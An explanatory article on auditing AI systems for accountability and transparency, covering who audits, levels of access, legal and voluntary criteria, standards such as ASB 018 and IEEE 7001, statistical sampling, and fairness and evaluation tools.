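# Auditing AI systems for accountability and transparency: methods, tools and reproducibility

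## What an audit of accountability and transparency examines

An AI audit is an independent assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, intended to hold someone accountable for the result. In an audit of accountability and transparency, the auditor checks whether regulators and users can find out what a system is, how it behaves and who is responsible for it. The system may do one narrow job, such as ranking job applicants, or it may be a general-purpose model, such as one that runs a chatbot. The organisations that usually matter are the developer, which builds the model or system, and the deployer, which uses it on or for other people. They are sometimes the same company.

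The word "audit" came to computing from field experiments on discrimination and from accountancy, and it still carries both meanings. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes experiments in which two testers who differ only in, say, ethnicity approach the same landlord, and researchers record any difference in treatment over many such visits. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces AI auditing to a 2014 article by Christian Sandvig and colleagues that applied this method to algorithms. In accountancy, an auditor checks a company's financial statements so that investors and lenders can rely on them. Much of the disagreement over what counts as an AI audit comes from whether people expect the auditor to expose something, as in the experiments, or to provide something closer to a certificate, as in accountancy.

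### Accountability and transparency

Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain a system's behaviour to others who can impose consequences. Those others, whom Kun calls a "forum", might be a court, a regulator, voters or a manager. The forum needs the power to request information, discuss it with whoever answers, and impose a sanction. According to Kun, there is no accountability without the sanction. Kun's model case is Magna Carta, under which any four of twenty-five elected barons could bring a complaint to the king, and the twenty-five could enforce redress by armed force.

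Transparency is the availability of accurate, usable information about a system to a named audience. The definition must include the audience because the same system can be transparent to one group but not to another.

Transparency and accountability can exist without each other. Suppose a benefits office buys an AI system that flags claims for a fraud check, and payments stop during the check. The office could publish the system's documentation, error rates and source code on its website. But if no official has to justify a flag, the office and its supplier blame each other, and no tribunal can order payments restored, claimants have transparency without accountability. Alternatively, the head of the office might have to justify every wrongly stopped payment to a tribunal that can award compensation, while letters to claimants don't mention the AI system and the tribunal receives the supplier's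 documents under seal. The office is then accountable for the system, but the people it affects know nothing about it.

How far accountability and transparency can exist without each other is debatable. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) treats transparency as a plausible requirement of accountability, and in the second office the tribunal does at least see the file. The paper also notes that the party with a right to the information need not be the party with the right to sanction. For example, an auditor could read the sealed documents and a legislature could act on the auditor's report.

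*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case of this kind in Rotterdam, where an automated welfare-fraud system was biased against immigrants and frequently labelled them as fraudsters.

### Audits, evaluations and assurance

An evaluation is a test or measurement of a system. Counting how often the benefits system flags honest claimants is an evaluation, whoever does it. The count becomes part of an audit when someone independent of the system's builders compares it with a stated requirement, so that somebody has to answer for a shortfall. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit by the same elements: independence, a specific target, stated expectations, and accountability as the purpose. They included 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and excluded papers that measured fairness or safety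 without considering a deployed system or consequences. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 audit tools and also hold that evaluation alone cannot make builders and operators answerable.

An auditor can test a system directly or check the quality of the organisation's own testing. Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024) call these direct assessment and indirect verification in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. Direct assessment guards better against rubber-stamping, but indirect verification is cheaper at scale and spares auditors from judging their own tests.

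Researchers disagree about whether an audit must end in a verdict. Lam and colleagues think it must, because they define an audit as determining whether a system meets a requirement, whereas a risk or impact assessment produces an open-ended list of concerns. Mökander and colleagues also include "risk audits", in which auditors ask open questions about how a system works, because compliance checks alone cannot cover a language model with thousands of possible uses. Both activities are worth doing, but the stricter definition has an advantage for accountability, because a tribunal cannot tell from a list of risks whether anyone failed to meet a requirement.

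Assurance is the justified confidence that outsiders gain from all this, and the term also covers the work of producing that confidence. A UK government roadmap, quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), refers to ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness" of AI systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most capable models. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. At the highest, which they consider not yet feasible, the auditor has checked enough to rule out significant deception as well as honest error.

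### Who does the auditing

Internal auditors work for the developer or deployer, but not on the team that built the system. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would call a product team's check of its own work "evaluation" or "assurance". Internal auditors can read internal documents, question colleagues and start long before release. But they lack independence, so managers can ignore their findings, narrow the scope or keep the report private. Birhane and colleagues note that internal auditors also risk retaliation.

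The organisation under audit hires contracted auditors from outside, typically from a consultancy or specialist firm. The contract can give them access that a journalist would not get, but it also gives the client some say over scope and publication. The auditors also have a reason to want the next contract, and this conflict of interest can weaken their findings. Lam and colleagues, most of whom work at an auditing firm, concede that neither the outcomes nor the procedures of most audits are published, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients.

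Auditors with no contract with the company they audit include academics, journalists, campaign groups and regulators. They choose their own targets and can publish what they find. They usually see only what the public can see, though regulators may have legal powers to demand evidence. Companies can dismiss their methods, and sometimes retaliate.

Researchers use the labels for these groups inconsistently. Here, a third-party audit is one by a body that did not build the system and does not sell or use it, so a contracted firm can qualify. Hartmann and colleagues reserve "third-party" for auditors without a contract and call contracted ones "second-party". Birhane and colleagues class anyone under contract as internal, including the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest online platforms. Lam and colleagues accept a paid auditor as independent if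 there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. Readers of an audit report are therefore better off ignoring the label and checking who chose the auditor, who paid, what the auditor could see and who could block publication.

### What they examine, and when

Mökander and colleagues divide what an audit examines into the organisation's governance, the model, and the application in use. They wrote about language models, but the division fits the benefits office well enough.

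A governance audit examines procedures, incentives and responsibilities. The auditor reconstructs how the system was developed, from its intended purpose through its training data to its tests, and identifies who was responsible for each part. In an office that uses the system to flag claims, for example, the auditor finds out who set the threshold for flagging a claim and who reads the complaints. This requires access to documents and premises, and interviews with staff.

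A model audit examines the trained model before anyone adapts it to a particular job. Mökander and colleagues suggest assessing its performance on varied tasks, its robustness to unexpected inputs, its truthfulness, and how easily an attacker could extract training data from it. They want auditors to be able to review the training data and change the model's parameters.

An application audit examines whether the finished product's purpose is lawful and how the product affects people in the setting where it is used. Here the auditor would measure errors among actual claimants and check whether caseworkers ever overrule a flag. Auditors often need only to send inputs, read the outputs and consult public documents.

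None of these audits can replace the others. A model audit can show little about unjust discrimination, because what counts as unjust varies with the context and the jurisdiction, and an application audit may never reveal how the developer gathered its data. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a sound test of one component as an assessment of the whole system. It is better for each audit to build on the findings of the previous one. If a model audit finds poor performance in Turkish, the application audit should check whether the office runs the system on claims written in Turkish.

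An audit's timing also affects what it can examine. An audit before deployment can catch a harm before anyone suffers it, and can cover rare or dangerous situations that nobody should wait to observe. However, it relies on guesses about how people will use the system, and outsiders can take part only if the developer invites them or they have a legal right to. After deployment, the auditor can study what the system actually did, and people with no special access can take part. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, so they want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds. Mökander and colleagues similarly call for continuous monitoring in addition to one-off audits.

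Birhane and colleagues surveyed audits in academia, journalism, government and industry, and conclude that neither the type of auditor nor the timing is the main determinant of whether an audit has consequences. The goal, the choice of target, the design and the communication of results can matter much more. This is a judgement from reading many cases rather than a measured effect, but it is a reason not to assume that an audit is good because it is external or done before deployment.

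### Access to the system

Black-box access means that an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. The auditor could, for example, submit two invented claims that differ only in the claimant's nationality and compare how the system flags them.

White-box access is the ability to inspect a model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the values the model computes as it handles an input). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses the term to also cover the ability to train the model further, which can reveal dormant harmful abilities.

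Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have black-box access at a minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. This is compatible with the argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and a developer who knows the test questions can fix only the answers to those questions.

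Casper and colleagues add another category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. This may be the most valuable kind of access for accountability, because inspecting the weights cannot show who approved the flagging threshold.

### What regulators and users need to know

To decide whether the office broke a rule, a regulator needs error rates for different groups of claimants, the methods behind those figures, system logs, the contract with the supplier and the names of the people who signed things off. A claimant has fewer, more urgent questions: whether an AI system played a part, which facts counted against the claim, and how to challenge the result. Even detailed test results would not answer them. Casper and colleagues point out that in the EU a person harmed by an automated decision may have a right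 to an explanation, which may in turn support a claim to a remedy.

There are also reasons to withhold some information from the public. Case files contain other people's personal data, and a full account of what triggers a flag would help people commit fraud. Brundage and colleagues argue similarly that many details about the most capable models are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version for everyone else. Users must then trust the auditor about whatever the summary leaves out, so they depend most on the auditor's independence.

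### Where an audit stops

An audit produces information that somebody else has to act on. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI Accountability Policy Report* describes accountability as a chain in which documentation, disclosure and access support independent evaluation, including audits, which then feeds into consequences such as liability and regulation. Birhane and colleagues found that only some of the audits they studied led to the accountability the auditors wanted. They also describe how much depends on enforcement powers. Britain's data-protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data, while the US standards agency NIST has no power to enforce its influential framework for managing AI risk.

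Even a powerful forum can do little with poor information. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines five audit reports on software that US forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. All five could pass as compliant with the relevant standard. Its drafters had meant laboratories to restrict the software's use wherever tests exposed failures, but none of the reports set such restrictions. Judges do use these limits when they have them. In two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated. Researchers use the term "audit washing" for the danger that a weak audit lends credibility to a system that has not earned it.

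Audits cannot capture some effects on society. Birhane and colleagues give the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power as examples. An audit needs a specific target and a stated expectation to measure it against, and harms that build up slowly across many systems have neither. If people in the benefits office's district stop applying because they fear a fraud check, the office's records will not include the claims they never made. Birhane and colleagues think such cases are likely to require moral or rights-based arguments.

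Within those bounds, the auditor first sets the criteria, because choosing a test requires knowing what would count as a failure. The auditor next selects tools, then secures access, data and computing power. The auditor can then score what the developer discloses, test the system's behaviour against the developer's claims, and find out whether users understand what they read. All of that evidence is used to trace decisions to the people responsible. A second team should be able to reach the same result before the auditor publishes the findings and presses for someone to act on them.

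## Choosing criteria that an auditor can test

A criterion is a requirement worded so that evidence can show whether an organisation meets it. "The system should be transparent" does not qualify, because two honest auditors could read the same file and disagree about whether the system passes. Auditors mostly draw their criteria from laws, voluntary company commitments and technical standards, and they nearly always have to reword these before they can test against them.

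### Legal duties

The main advantage of legal criteria is that an organisation can't dismiss them as the auditor's private opinion, and a regulator who learns of a breach can act on it. But statutes are often vaguer than an auditor would like, and the dates when they take effect can change.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has both problems. Article 11 requires the provider of a "high-risk" system (usually its developer) to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and to keep it up to date. High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex III also covers systems that help public authorities grant or withdraw essential benefits, so it would probably cover the benefits office's system in the earlier example if the office were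 in the EU. Annex IV sets the documentation's minimum contents, including the system's intended purpose, design, data, known limits and arrangements for human oversight. It also requires test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, which are unusually useful for accountability because an auditor can easily see whether a signature is missing.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, delays of 16 and 12 months. The European Commission had wanted to tie the dates to the arrival of harmonised standards, the technical standards meant to spell out how a provider can comply. The final law instead sets fixed dates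 that apply whether or not the standards are ready, as Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains. An auditor in December 2027 may therefore be checking compliance with a binding duty without an agreed account of what satisfies it.

Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, describes the changes as "more cosmetic than real" and a way for Brussels to buy time. If Raposo is right about the changes, Annex IV remains a good guide to what developers will have to produce. An auditor can use it now, as long as the audit report states that the duty is not yet binding.

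Article 53 covers general-purpose models, and its duties have applied since August 2025. The provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body for these models), give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. The Omnibus did not roll back anything already in force, according to the information page *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, writes that the AI Office's enforcement powers over these models start on 2 August 2026. Each duty has its own audience, and a developer could satisfy the AI Office with a document that users never see, so a criterion based on Article 53 has to name the audience.

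It may also be unclear who the duty applies to. Mills points out that a deployer who substantially modifies someone else's system, or repurposes it for a high-risk use, takes on the provider's obligations. The auditor should settle this first, because otherwise the deployer and the supplier may each produce an incomplete file, assuming the other has written the missing part.

In the United States, the main laws on the most capable AI models are state laws. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework and publish a transparency report with each new model. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, but the transparency report must describe the extent to which third-party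 evaluators were involved. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Auditors should take its scope and start date from the amended text, because summaries of the original bill can be misleading.

Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to commission independent third-party audits every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The law also sets rules on access to the results, how long to keep them and what to publish. Developers must publish a framework on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and internal governance, update it annually, and issue a transparency report before deploying a new or modified model. An audit that only checks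 a developer against its own framework can't be stricter than the framework, so much will depend on how specific the frameworks are. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. California's SB 813, also from 2026, instead calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for such auditors.

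### Voluntary commitments

A company's promise can cover matters that no legislature has addressed, and the company can hardly object when an auditor tests whether the promise was kept. However, the company usually chooses the wording and can change it later.

The most prominent recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers. The accord creates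 no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

On 3 December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

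Two details make these commitments hard to audit. First, the companies hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what the company will count as a failure. The auditor could use that month to press for measurable standards, but it also has a new client to please. Second, in the White House statement that Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January, so a company could keep that promise even if its committee never met.

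Outsiders cannot fill the gap with the government's own framework for testing frontier models, which is also voluntary. The White House finalised the framework in August 2026 but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Standards

Standards give auditors and the organisations they audit a shared vocabulary and let auditors compare organisations. Most standards concern how an organisation manages AI, so they are less useful for judging whether a particular system treated someone properly.

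NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is updating it. The framework is voluntary, but Transparency Coalition reports that state lawmakers use it as a baseline. It groups desirable outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome under "govern" is that the organisation documents who is responsible for AI risk and makes this clear to its teams. An auditor can ask for the document and then ask several employees, separately, who would take a faulty system offline. If their answers differ from one another or from the document, the organisation has not achieved the outcome. The framework has no pass marks, so the auditor must decide how many wrong answers amount to a failure.

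ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. Certification bodies can certify an organisation against it. An auditor can check whether the organisation assesses risks and impacts, audits itself, has managers review the results, and corrects what it finds. The organisation may leave out some of the standard's listed controls if it justifies the omission, and an auditor would benefit from reading those justifications early. A certificate is evidence of a working process, but a certified benefits office could still stop payments to many honest claimants.

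ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system, such as its context of use, models and data. An auditor can go through the taxonomy and record which items the developer supplies and to whom. This can reveal omissions that a reader might miss in a well-written document, although the taxonomy does not specify which omissions matter.

IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closest to a ready-made test. It recognises five audiences, which are users, the general public and bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each audience has its own scale from level 0, no transparency, to level 5. For users, the levels are roughly these:

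| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works, with example scenarios |
| 2 | Interactive training material in which the user can rehearse |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

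A system can score well for one audience and badly for another. The benefits system might reach a high level on the scale for investigators because it keeps detailed records, while caseworkers have only a manual. Claimants don't operate the system, so they probably belong with the public and bystanders. A good score for "users" would therefore be weak evidence of what claimants learn.

The standard does not fix one level for every system, so someone has to choose a target level for each audience before the assessment, ideally based on the harm that a misunderstanding could cause. An auditor testing for level 3 can then open a sample of flagged claims and request an explanation for each. Checking whether the explanations are correct requires a separate criterion.

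### Turning a vague duty into a criterion

Suppose that the benefits office has a duty that reads "users must be informed". The office could claim to comply by training its caseworkers, or by adding a sentence to the privacy notice on its website. To rule such claims in or out, the auditor needs the purpose of the duty. If it is to let people contest a wrong flag, then claimants are the ones who need to know, and they need to know in time to do something about it. A testable version might read:

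> When a flag from the AI system leads the office to stop a payment, the office sends the claimant a letter no later than the day the payment stops. The letter states that an AI system flagged the claim, which facts prompted the flag, how to challenge the decision, and which official is responsible for it.

The evidence is the office's payment records, the system's log of flags, and copies of the letters with their dispatch dates. A letter template is not enough, because it shows only what the office intended to send. The auditor should draw the sample from the payment records, because the archive of letters omits claimants who were never sent one.

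The auditor picks stopped payments at random and checks each letter for the date and the four statements. Suppose the threshold is that at least 99% of affected claimants receive a complete letter on time. If the office were failing exactly 1% of them, the chance of finding no failures in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99^300, or just under 5%. An auditor who finds no failures in such a sample can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the office fails fewer than 1% of claimants.

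This rule is strict. An office that fails only one claimant in 500 would have at least one bad letter in about 45% of such samples. A larger sample can allow an occasional failure. For example, 473 cases with at most one failure give about the same confidence. But the auditor has to choose the sample size and the permitted number of failures beforehand. An auditor who starts with 300 cases, finds one bad letter and only then extends the sample to 473 will pass too many bad offices, because those that fail the first test get another.

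What counts as a failure also needs to be written down before the test. A sampled case fails if the letter is late or lacks any of the four statements. It also fails if the office can't find the records, because otherwise bad record-keeping would improve the score. If the office can't produce a full list of stopped payments, it fails the criterion outright. If the sample contains more failures than the rule allows, the auditor reports that the office has not demonstrated compliance, which is a weaker finding than proof that it falls short of 99%. The finding should name the period and the version of the system that the sample came from.

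The figure of 99% is a judgement about how many people may lose a payment without a proper explanation. Statistics cannot justify that judgement, and claimants' representatives are at least as entitled to make it as the office is. The criterion also does not measure whether anyone understands the letter, since an office could pass by putting all four statements into one dense paragraph on page three. Testing whether claimants understand it requires a different kind of test, with actual readers.

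### A standard that inadequate audits could satisfy

The study of probabilistic genotyping software by Jin and colleagues shows what can happen when a standard leaves such steps out. This software can analyze samples that contain DNA from several people. It compares a crime-scene sample with a suspect's profile and produces a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. An analyst first has to enter some estimates, notably how many people's DNA the sample contains. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, reported in March 2025 that 91 US laboratories used it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

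A laboratory must validate the software before using it in casework, and Jin and colleagues treat this validation as an audit. They collected the five validation reports, which total more than 280 pages, in a public repository. Two came from New York City's laboratory and the others from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach. The researchers extracted every requirement containing the word "shall" from the relevant standard, ASB 018, which dates from 2020. They read ambiguous requirements as permissively as possible and looked in each report for a passage that could satisfy each one. All five reports complied in this sense. The researchers then compared the reports with the standard's goals, which they inferred from its text and an accompanying factsheet, and found shortfalls at every stage of the audit.

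Some of the audits tested the software without its user. In Palm Beach and Maryland, the tests used the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case does not know and may get wrong. In New York's second audit, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the report linked several of the software's false negatives to these mistakes. The same report claimed that a "trained analyst" would notice and correct certain errors, but the laboratory did not test this.

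The reports also did not clearly define a passing result, and none of the five called any result unacceptable. All five said that likelihood ratios for true contributors "should be high", but gave no number. In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate reached 16%. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", though it had not written down what it expected. New York's first report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix".

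Sample sizes varied widely, and no laboratory explained why its own was sufficient. Maryland measured how much results varied between repeated runs using a single four-person sample, while New York's second audit used eight samples with two to five contributors. All five tested accuracy only on one-person samples, which are among the least likely to cause problems, although the standard also considers simple two-person mixtures suitable. The reports often left out details that an outsider would need to check them, such as the range of mixture proportions.

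Jin and colleagues attribute these shortfalls to how ASB 018 is written. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors, and a laboratory can do either with very little testing. It covers accuracy and user inputs in separate requirements, so a laboratory can satisfy both without measuring how bad inputs affect accuracy. Under the standard, test samples should represent the laboratory's intended casework, but the laboratory does not have to state what that casework is. The standard often does not specify who must do the work, and some reports contain signs that the software's developer carried out part or all of the audit.

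The study covers only five of the hundred or so reports that probably exist. All five concern the same program, and they share wording that may come from the developer's template. Only Maryland's report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the others predate it. An accreditation body might also read the requirements more strictly than the researchers did. The study therefore shows what the standard permits, but not how often laboratories take advantage of this. What the standard permits still matters, because the court in *U.S. v. Anderson* counted compliance with the relevant standards, including those of ASB 018's publisher, in favour of admitting the software's evidence.

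### Detailed checklists and broad principles

The DNA study seems to support detailed criteria, though it may not settle the matter. A detailed checklist tells an organisation what to prepare, makes audits comparable, and gives a friendly auditor less room to be generous. Vague rules can even let an organisation decide that it is exempt, a criticism researchers have made of New York City's law on hiring tools.

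Broad principles also have advantages. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise. A law that prescribed particular tests for frontier models could require auditors to keep running those tests long after they had stopped being informative. Detailed criteria also take away discretion that a competent auditor may need in an unusual case.

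Jin and colleagues recommend specifying who does what, the minimum they must do, and the preliminary steps on which everything else depends. A standard can let the organisation choose the metric and the threshold, provided the organisation commits to a definition of acceptable performance that a test could show it has failed to meet. ASB 018, for example, would have to make each laboratory state which mixtures it intends to analyse and hold it to that range, but would not have to make every laboratory test five-person mixtures. Similarly, under the White House Accord, each company could write its own minimum standards if it had to include measurable limits and give the standards to the auditor before testing began.

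Some organisations will surely choose lenient thresholds, but other people can at least see those thresholds and challenge them. If Maryland's laboratory had announced in advance that it would accept a false negative rate of 16%, defence lawyers and prosecutors could have argued about the figure, whereas they could hardly dispute a criterion such as "high sensitivity". The risk of leniency is also a reason to involve people outside the audited profession in drafting the criteria, and Jin and colleagues particularly want defence lawyers to take part.

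There is disagreement about how far standards should fit existing practice. Researchers cited by Jin and colleagues found a gap between a transparency standard and system designers' understanding of transparency, and proposed bringing the standard closer to that understanding. This would probably help adoption, since people tend to ignore standards they find alien. But three of the five DNA audits could satisfy ASB 018 even though the laboratories had finished them before it existed, which suggests that the standard demanded little that was new. Such an easy fit is a bad sign when a standard is meant to change what organisations do.

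Jin and colleagues recommend that anyone drafting a standard work out the least that someone could do and still comply. If that minimum would not achieve the standard's purpose, the wording needs another step or a number. Nobody will anticipate every evasion, so it also makes sense for the audit to ask separately whether the purpose has been met, and to require an answer even when every item on the checklist has passed. A laboratory that had met all of ASB 018's requirements would then still have had to write down which DNA samples its analysts should not use the software on.

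## Choosing tools, and the stages of an audit they leave uncovered

An auditor can test the criterion for the benefits office's letters with a list of payments, a random-number generator and a spreadsheet. Other criteria need specialist software, because nobody can compare error rates across dozens of groups by hand or read a chatbot's answers to 50,000 questions. Hundreds of tools exist, but they are concentrated on a few tasks, and there is little evidence that most of them work.

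### What the available tools cover

Ojewale and colleagues collected the 390 tools in their catalogue between August 2022 and September 2023. They counted any software, service, framework or document that people use, or could use, for AI audits, and sorted the tools into seven stages of an audit. They also interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build audit tools, at 24 organisations in North America and Europe.

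| Stage | Purpose | Tools | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms worth investigating | 43 | AI Incident Database, Algorithmic Equity Toolkit |
| Standards identification and management | Set the principles and norms that guide the audit | 184 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, model cards |
| Transparency infrastructure | Give auditors controlled access to a company's models or data | 12 | NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, Airbnb's Project Lighthouse |
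| Data collection | Gather evidence about how a system treats people | 42 | Mozilla's YouTube Regrets, Selenium |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain a model's behaviour | 116 | Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 |
| Audit communication | Present results to a wider audience | 2 | Google's Facets |
| Advocacy | Organise action in response to the harms found | 13 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, Para |

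These counts come from the paper's text; its summary table gives slightly higher ones. They add up to 412 rather than 390, probably because some tools serve more than one stage.

Tools for setting standards or measuring performance make up 300 of the 412 entries. The two communication tools help people visualise datasets, and the researchers found no registry where auditors could publish their reports. They also found no tool for cleaning and organising audit data, although one government auditor said "figuring out what different tables are" and similar chores made up 90% of the work.

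The number of tools in a category shows only roughly what auditors lack. An auditor can write a clear report in a word processor, and 75 of the 184 standards tools are statements of principle or similar documents, which are easy to produce and hard to test against. But the researchers searched hardest in the categories where they had found the fewest tools, so the gaps probably aren't due to too little searching. The interviews also suggest the gaps are real, since auditors described tools for communication and advocacy mostly as things they wished they had. The catalogue is now three years old, and most of its tools are in English and from Western organisations.

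Ojewale and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022). In that survey, 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, but only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit. Two auditors can therefore use the same software and still conduct very different audits. Over 65% said they lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time, and software cannot supply one.

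Many auditors build their own tools. Some told Ojewale and colleagues that existing tools could not handle the scale of the systems they examined, or would only complicate the work. One internal auditor said that controlling the testing infrastructure gave the team's verdicts weight within the organisation. But private tools are harder for outsiders to check, and their builders have to maintain them.

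### Fairness toolkits

A fairness toolkit compares how a system treats different groups. Fairlearn, which started at Microsoft in 2018 and became an independent project in 2021, is a typical example. The auditor chooses one or more metrics and supplies the system's decision about each person, the correct decision, and the person's group. Fairlearn then calculates each metric for each group.

The choice of metric can decide the result. Suppose the benefits office's system has processed 10,000 claims from two groups, and investigators have checked every flag:

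| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Claims flagged | 400 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Flags that proved wrong | 300 | 150 |

In both groups, 75% of flags are wrong, but 7.5% of all claimants in group B face a mistaken fraud check, against 3.75% in group A. The system therefore treats the groups alike by the first metric and differently by the second. The software can calculate both figures, but it can't determine which one the office's legal duty applies to.

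The "correct decision" is also hard to supply, because the office investigates only the claims that the system flags and doesn't know how many of the other 9,400 are fraudulent. If it marks them all as honest, Fairlearn will calculate that the system misses no fraud. To get a real figure, an auditor has to have the office investigate a random sample of unflagged claims.

AI Fairness 360, from IBM, also calculates fairness metrics, for both a model's decisions and its training data. It includes algorithms for reducing bias too, and IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* describes nine in the initial release. A developer may find these useful, but an auditor who repairs a system and then assesses the repair is no longer independent.

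Fairlearn is better maintained than AI Fairness 360. Fairlearn's developers released version 0.14.0 on 7 June 2026, eight months after the previous version, according to the *fairlearn* page on piwheels, an index of Python packages. AI Fairness 360 version 0.6.1 dates from April 2024, according to piwheels' *aif360* page, and was still the latest version in May 2026, according to DepScope, a site that rates the health of software packages. The *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows 210 open issues and no new code for more than a year.

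An unmaintained toolkit can still calculate simple ratios correctly, but it may stop working with newer versions of the software around it, or faults that users find may go uncorrected. Maintained tools have faults too. Fairlearn's *v0.12.0* release notes, from December 2024, mention a fix to bootstrapping for cases where some people's group is missing. Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. An auditor who used an earlier version on such data might want to run the analysis again, which is possible only if the audit file records the version.

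### AI Verify and Inspect

AI Verify, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, combines software tests with a checklist about process. An organisation using it supplies a trained model, test data and checklist answers with supporting documents. The software tests fairness, explainability and robustness, and reports the results alongside the checklist answers. This covers more of an audit than a fairness toolkit does, but AI Verify has no pass marks, and the organisation can use it to assess itself. The auditor still has to set thresholds and check the supporting documents.

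The original AI Verify tests were for models that classify things or predict numbers. For chatbots and other general-purpose models, auditors can use an evaluation framework such as Inspect, open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The auditor supplies a set of tasks, each usually paired with a target answer or marking guidance. They also specify how to score the results and how the model should attempt the tasks, for example with a single reply or as an agent that can run code. Inspect runs the tasks and saves a log of prompts, replies and scores.

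The log is probably the most valuable part for an audit, because a second person can read the replies and dispute individual marks. This is especially important when another AI model does the marking, since a biased marker can distort every score. But Inspect can run a poor test as smoothly as a good one, so the auditor has to justify the tasks separately.

*Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop abstract based on the same 35 interviews, describes many evaluation methods as monolingual and detached from context. It also reports that the performance of language models varied significantly across the six languages tested. If the benefits office used a chatbot to answer claimants' questions, a good score in English would be weak evidence that it answers well in Turkish.

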